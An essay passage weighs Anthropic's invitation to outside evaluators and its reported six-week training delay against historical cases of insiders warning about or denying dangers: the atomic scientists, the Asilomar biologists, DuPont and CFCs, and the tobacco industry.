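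Inviting an inspector shows that a company is careful only if the company can't remove the inspector later. If it can, a careless company may issue the same invitation and end the arrangement before a damaging report appears. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, the organisation Amodei named as an example, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. That is better than a veto, but it doesn't settle whether METR would keep its access after a very bad report. The commitment may also have been a smaller concession than it seemed in September, since Amodei notes that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry, and Anthropic's competitors may soon have to accept them too.

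The invitation is modest evidence that Anthropic thinks it has behaved well, but it isn't evidence about how likely AI is to kill anyone. The evaluators' findings could be evidence about that risk, because they would give outsiders facts that don't depend on the company's word.

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model because it could not yet meet the higher standard of security and alignment it had set for the next generation. The start of *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei was prepared to extend it, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before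 using any new frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up nearly half its lead. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and some commenters doubted that Anthropic had given up that much. One asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to safety problems that autumn. If both are right, the delay barely reduced Anthropic's lead.

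A third commenter replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. This is plausible, because hundreds of employees must know whether the delay is real, and Coxon had shown in September how much attention a dissatisfied employee can get. Anthropic had also been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, and shareholders can sue a company whose chief executive misleads them. Inventing a delay would therefore be risky, but describing a convenient one in flattering terms would be much less so. An embedded evaluator could tell the difference by checking whether the training run had been ready to start in November.

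Even a costly delay would have more than one explanation. Part of its purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. A company that cared only about money would also want to protect them. The time spent on alignment is better evidence of concern about AI itself.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a less flattering account, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see. This makes the delay harder to read as a signal, because a forced choice is weak evidence of what a company values.

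But if the delay was real, voluntary and expensive, it would show that Amodei believes in slowing down. It wouldn't show that he is right to believe people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction. However, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, Amodei could be completely sincere and still be wrong about what a six-week delay can achieve.

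## What earlier warnings by insiders show

Nobody can yet check Amodei's forecasts against events, but we now know who was right in some older arguments about insiders' motives. Atomic physicists warned about the bomb they had built, and biologists warned about their own experiments. DuPont spent a decade resisting limits on one of its chemicals and then asked for them. Tobacco companies denied for even longer that cigarettes were deadly.

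### The atomic scientists

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished a secret memorandum for the Secretary of War's advisers. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to catch up fully. The report predicted that the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration".

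The Franck Report advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, arguing that it would destroy the trust that an international agreement needed. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. An international board could then ration uranium or keep account of every pound mined.

The scientists knew that readers would wonder why they were speaking at all. They wrote that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy", but that their knowledge of the danger obliged them to offer advice. They also explained why they were reluctant to see their country use the weapon they had built. They had feared that Germany would build one first, and Germany had now surrendered.

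The public campaign began after Hiroshima. In October 1945 the May-Johnson bill proposed a commission of soldiers and civilians to control atomic energy, and prison terms of up to ten years for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the project's main sites travelled to Washington to lobby against it. According to Garisto's history for the American Physical Society, they argued that civilians should be in control, that secrecy would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November, and a rival bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

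Observers attributed much of this to guilt. TIME's *The Atomic Age* described the scientists as talking and acting like "the world's guilty men". According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, an army officer who handled their request to declassify the June memorandum thought they wanted to prove they had seen the problems before the bombs fell. The scientists also had a professional interest, because many physicists believed the bill threatened their whole discipline.

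The dates help to separate these motives. Remorse over Hiroshima can't explain a memorandum that the scientists wrote two months before it. A wish for publicity can't explain it either, since the army stamped the document secret and made only six copies in that series. The interest in open research was already present in June, when Franck and colleagues asked for as much freedom for peaceful work as safety allowed, but it was much more prominent in the autumn. That interest didn't dictate what physicists thought, since Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the May-Johnson bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

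The Franck Report's main forecast was right. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had expected it to take up to twenty. Soviet spies had helped, though, so the forecast came true partly for a reason the scientists had not given. The arms race they predicted also followed. The scientists were too cautious about the weapons' power. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the one that destroyed Nagasaki two months after the report was roughly that strong.

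Their gloomier claims are harder to judge. Franck and colleagues doubted that a large stockpile would protect the United States from sudden attack, and saw no alternative to a treaty except scattering its cities and industries. The country did not scatter its cities, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. According to a summary of Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), the movement also warned that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. That hasn't happened, but the warning had no date attached, and people still disagree about how much is due to deterrence and how much to luck.

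Many of the physicists felt guilty in 1945, but a senator who dismissed what they said about the American monopoly for that reason would have made a serious mistake. Their professional interest gave him a better reason to look closely at what they wanted the law to say about secrecy.

### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His laboratory was considering putting the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object and later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg postponed the *E. coli* part of the work.

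Three years later, he and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to do the same. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) called for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt might end some worthwhile research.

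Scientists everywhere observed the halt. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what to do next. On the third evening, lawyers warned them that they could be personally liable for an accident. Fredrickson thinks this warning strengthened their resolve to reach an agreement. The next morning they voted to resume work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. Only four or five people voted against. One was James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the letter asking for the halt but now wanted the research to go ahead without such rules.

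The signatories appeared to be acting against their own interests. They worked in a fiercely competitive field, and David Baltimore, for example, put aside his own polio research. But two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed a key method for recombining DNA, and their universities had quietly sought a patent on it. Berg was horrified to learn of this a few weeks before the conference. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks people would have seen the scientists' self-regulation as a way to get rich quickly if the patent had become known in time. Boyer later co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, whose shares doubled in value when it went public in 1980.

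Opponents attributed different motives to the same people. Watson soon dismissed the affair as the work of paranoid scientists afraid of their own bad dreams. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The historian Luis Campos says people still remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility, as needless harm to science, or as a self-serving attempt to avoid regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

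The case for Asilomar comes partly from its organisers. In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), two of them argue that scientists benefited from being open and careful. Officials accepted guidelines that were strict at first but easy to relax as people learned more, and the United States avoided a restrictive national law. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* is also favourable and credits the scientists' efforts with calming the public.

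The main criticism is that the scientists answered only the question they knew best. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* points out that they concentrated on keeping dangerous organisms inside the laboratory. They left out ethics and weapons, and did not consider what would happen when companies deliberately released modified crops, which later caused bitter disputes around the world. The article adds that the people who wrote the recommendations "stood to gain the most from a permissive regime". Berg and Singer accept that they left ethics off the agenda on purpose, saying that they had too little time and that the applications were still too speculative.

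The scientists also fought to keep control of the rules. A bill by Kennedy would have set up a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg told Congress that such proposals would "stultify the creativity and initiative" behind the discovery. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on the subject, and none became law.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held its own inquiry, appointing a review board whose members included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that the board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, after which the city in effect turned the existing federal guidelines into local law. These outsiders had no research to protect, yet they reached much the same safety rules as the scientists. That suggests self-interest had not badly distorted the rules,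 though it doesn't answer the complaint that the scientists left out some questions.

The danger the scientists had feared in the laboratory did not materialise. Others had argued from the start that the new organisms posed no risk, and Berg and Singer concede that this view was correct. By 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The safety rules can't explain this record, because officials began to relax them in 1978 and had removed most of them within a few years. Scientists also learned that DNA moves between species in nature.

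Recombinant DNA is therefore a well-documented case of a warning that proved exaggerated, although some people exaggerated far more than others. The 1974 letter said only that nobody knew enough to rule out the danger, which was true. The mayor of Cambridge talked about incurable diseases and monsters. Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge the conference by what scientists found out afterwards. He is right if we are asking whether the participants acted sensibly, but we need the later findings to tell whether a sincere and well-informed warning can be wrong.

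In 1978 Berg drafted a new letter to correct the record on the warning, which had appeared in three leading journals at once. The draft said that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published it, because Kennedy had dropped his bill and the letter no longer seemed necessary.

The participants also missed a real danger. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The conference did not cover weapons because a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them.

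People who judge warnings by what the speaker gives up would have found this one very persuasive, because the signatories knew the subject better than almost anyone and their warning delayed their own work. That sacrifice was good evidence that they were worried, as such sacrifices usually are, but it would have led a listener to overestimate the danger. Their interests were more useful for understanding the argument over who should write the rules.

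### DuPont changes sides

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs.

Smith (1998) divides DuPont's response into phases. From 1975 to 1986 the company led the industry's opposition to further controls and publicly denied that the science justified cutting CFC production. From 1986 to 1988 it lobbied for a quick and binding international agreement, and for a stronger one. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them. David Doniger, an environmental lawyer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont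 Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that a late conversion was "better than no conversion at all".

*Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, makes the change look later and less complete. In 1987 DuPont told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", and Greenpeace says the company campaigned against effective controls even after the protocol. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the company stood by its 1975 promise to stop production if there was evidence of harm, but he did not think that condition had been met yet. On 15 March a NASA-organised scientific panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop production.

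The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The important word in the 1987 testimony is "unilateral". A law that applied only in the United States would have hurt DuPont and helped its foreign competitors, while a treaty would have bound them all. DuPont could oppose such a law and later support a treaty if it had changed only its view of which was more likely.

People disagree about how much of the change came from DuPont having substitutes to sell. Some European producers suspected at the time that American companies had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, partly support this view, arguing that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers new and more profitable markets. But they also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole over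 Antarctica and the threat of US regulation.

Substitutes alone can't explain the timing. In *Du Pont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), DuPont wrote that it had published research in 1980 identifying alternatives for some but not all uses of CFCs. It kept opposing controls for about six years after that research. According to Greenpeace, it suspended its research on alternatives when Ronald Reagan became president because it no longer expected the government to act. Some substitutes still weren't ready in 1988, when DuPont warned that people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in a breeze if the new chemicals came too late.

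The most likely explanation is that substitutes made a treaty tolerable, and perhaps profitable, for DuPont once the ozone hole had made some kind of regulation probable. Customers had little reason to pay more for a new chemical while the old one was legal. DuPont then resembled the bootleggers who, for profit, supported the same Sunday closing laws that Baptists supported on moral grounds, with environmental groups in the Baptists' role.

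CFCs destroyed ozone throughout this period, regardless of what DuPont said about them. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, a 2018 review, credits the Montreal Protocol with halting 99% of the world's production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty needed several revisions to achieve this. Falkner (2005) calls the original agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, so a company's support for a rule did not prove that the rule was strong enough.

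Someone who distrusted DuPont because it profited from CFCs would have been right to discount its denials before 1986, but wrong to reject the treaty in 1987 because DuPont might profit from that too.

### An industry that denied what it knew

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. One of them, Richard Doll, quit smoking because of his own results. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm the link.

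In public, however, the companies denied that smoking was harmful. In January 1954 most of the large American manufacturers paid for an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health", and promised to fund research into the question. They also used old false alarms to discredit the true warning, reminding readers that critics had blamed tobacco over the centuries for "practically every disease of the human body" and had dropped the charges one by one.

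The denials continued for decades. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memorandum that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1969 an executive at the same company wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that the main companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

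Health campaigners accused the companies of lying for profit, and they were mostly right. This is one of the few disputes in which we have good evidence of what the speakers believed, because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Most of their customers didn't see that evidence in time for it to help them.

A smoker in 1954 could have reasonably discounted the cigarette companies' denial that smoking was dangerous, knowing only their interest in the matter. They would have denied the danger whether or not it was real, so the denial was almost no evidence either way. He needed the studies to learn that smoking was deadly.

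People often cite the tobacco companies to explain why they distrust AI companies. Like the comparison with drug trials, this one gives more reason to doubt a company's assurances than its warnings. The tobacco companies hid a danger to protect their sales, which is a poor reason to conclude that a company announcing a danger must be making it up.

### Motive and accuracy compared

| Speakers | Their interest | Motives that others imputed | What turned out to be true | Would judging by motive have helped? |
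|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists | Open research and political influence | Guilt, and a wish to look far-sighted | The American monopoly was brief and an arms race followed, but no nuclear war so far | No, on the forecast; somewhat, on secrecy rules |
| Biologists | Delay to their work, but control of the rules | Paranoia, or avoiding regulation | The laboratory danger was minimal | No, on the danger; yes, on who should regulate |
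| DuPont | CFC sales, then a market for substitutes | Profit, both before and after it changed sides | CFCs destroyed ozone throughout | Yes, before 1986; no, afterwards |
| Tobacco companies | Cigarette sales | Profit | Smoking killed people, and the companies knew | Yes |

The rule "disbelieve people who profit" works for tobacco and for DuPont's early denials, but not for the treaty. The rule "believe people who make a sacrifice" fails for the biologists. Knowing the speakers' interests would have been more useful for predicting which policies they would support. The physicists opposed secrecy, the biologists opposed outside regulators, and DuPont opposed rules that its competitors could escape.

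Outsiders settled most of the factual questions with evidence that did not depend on the speaker. Doctors counted cancers, atmospheric scientists measured ozone, and biologists found in the laboratory that the organisms were harmless. Only the physicists' forecast of an arms race could not be checked until the race had begun, when it was too late to prevent it.

### The warnings that people forget

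We can't tell from four cases how often insiders are right. People remember these cases because something dramatic followed, or because scientists did something they had never done before. An engineer who warned in 1962 of a disaster that never happened probably doesn't appear in any history book.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose insiders give 100 warnings and 10 are correct. Historians write about 9 of the correct warnings, because disasters leave records, but only 3 of the 90 false ones. A reader who studies these 12 cases will find that 9 of them, or 75%, were correct, although only 10% of all the warnings were.

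Denials have the same problem. Both of the self-interested denials here were false, but denials that turn out to be right rarely become famous. For example, Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, denied that they caused diseases of the immune system. Lawsuits drove it into bankruptcy in 1995, and in 1999 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence that implants cause such diseases, though implants often cause other problems, such as ruptures.

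Some warnings are also hard to classify even afterwards, because heeding them may have prevented the predicted harm. The biologists' case is unusually clear because scientists continued the supposedly dangerous experiments after most of the rules had been lifted.

None of the four closely matches an AI company that warns about its main product while racing to improve it. The physicists worked for the government, and the biologists worked mostly for universities. DuPont publicly accepted the danger only after outside scientists had measured the damage, and by then it was planning to sell something else.
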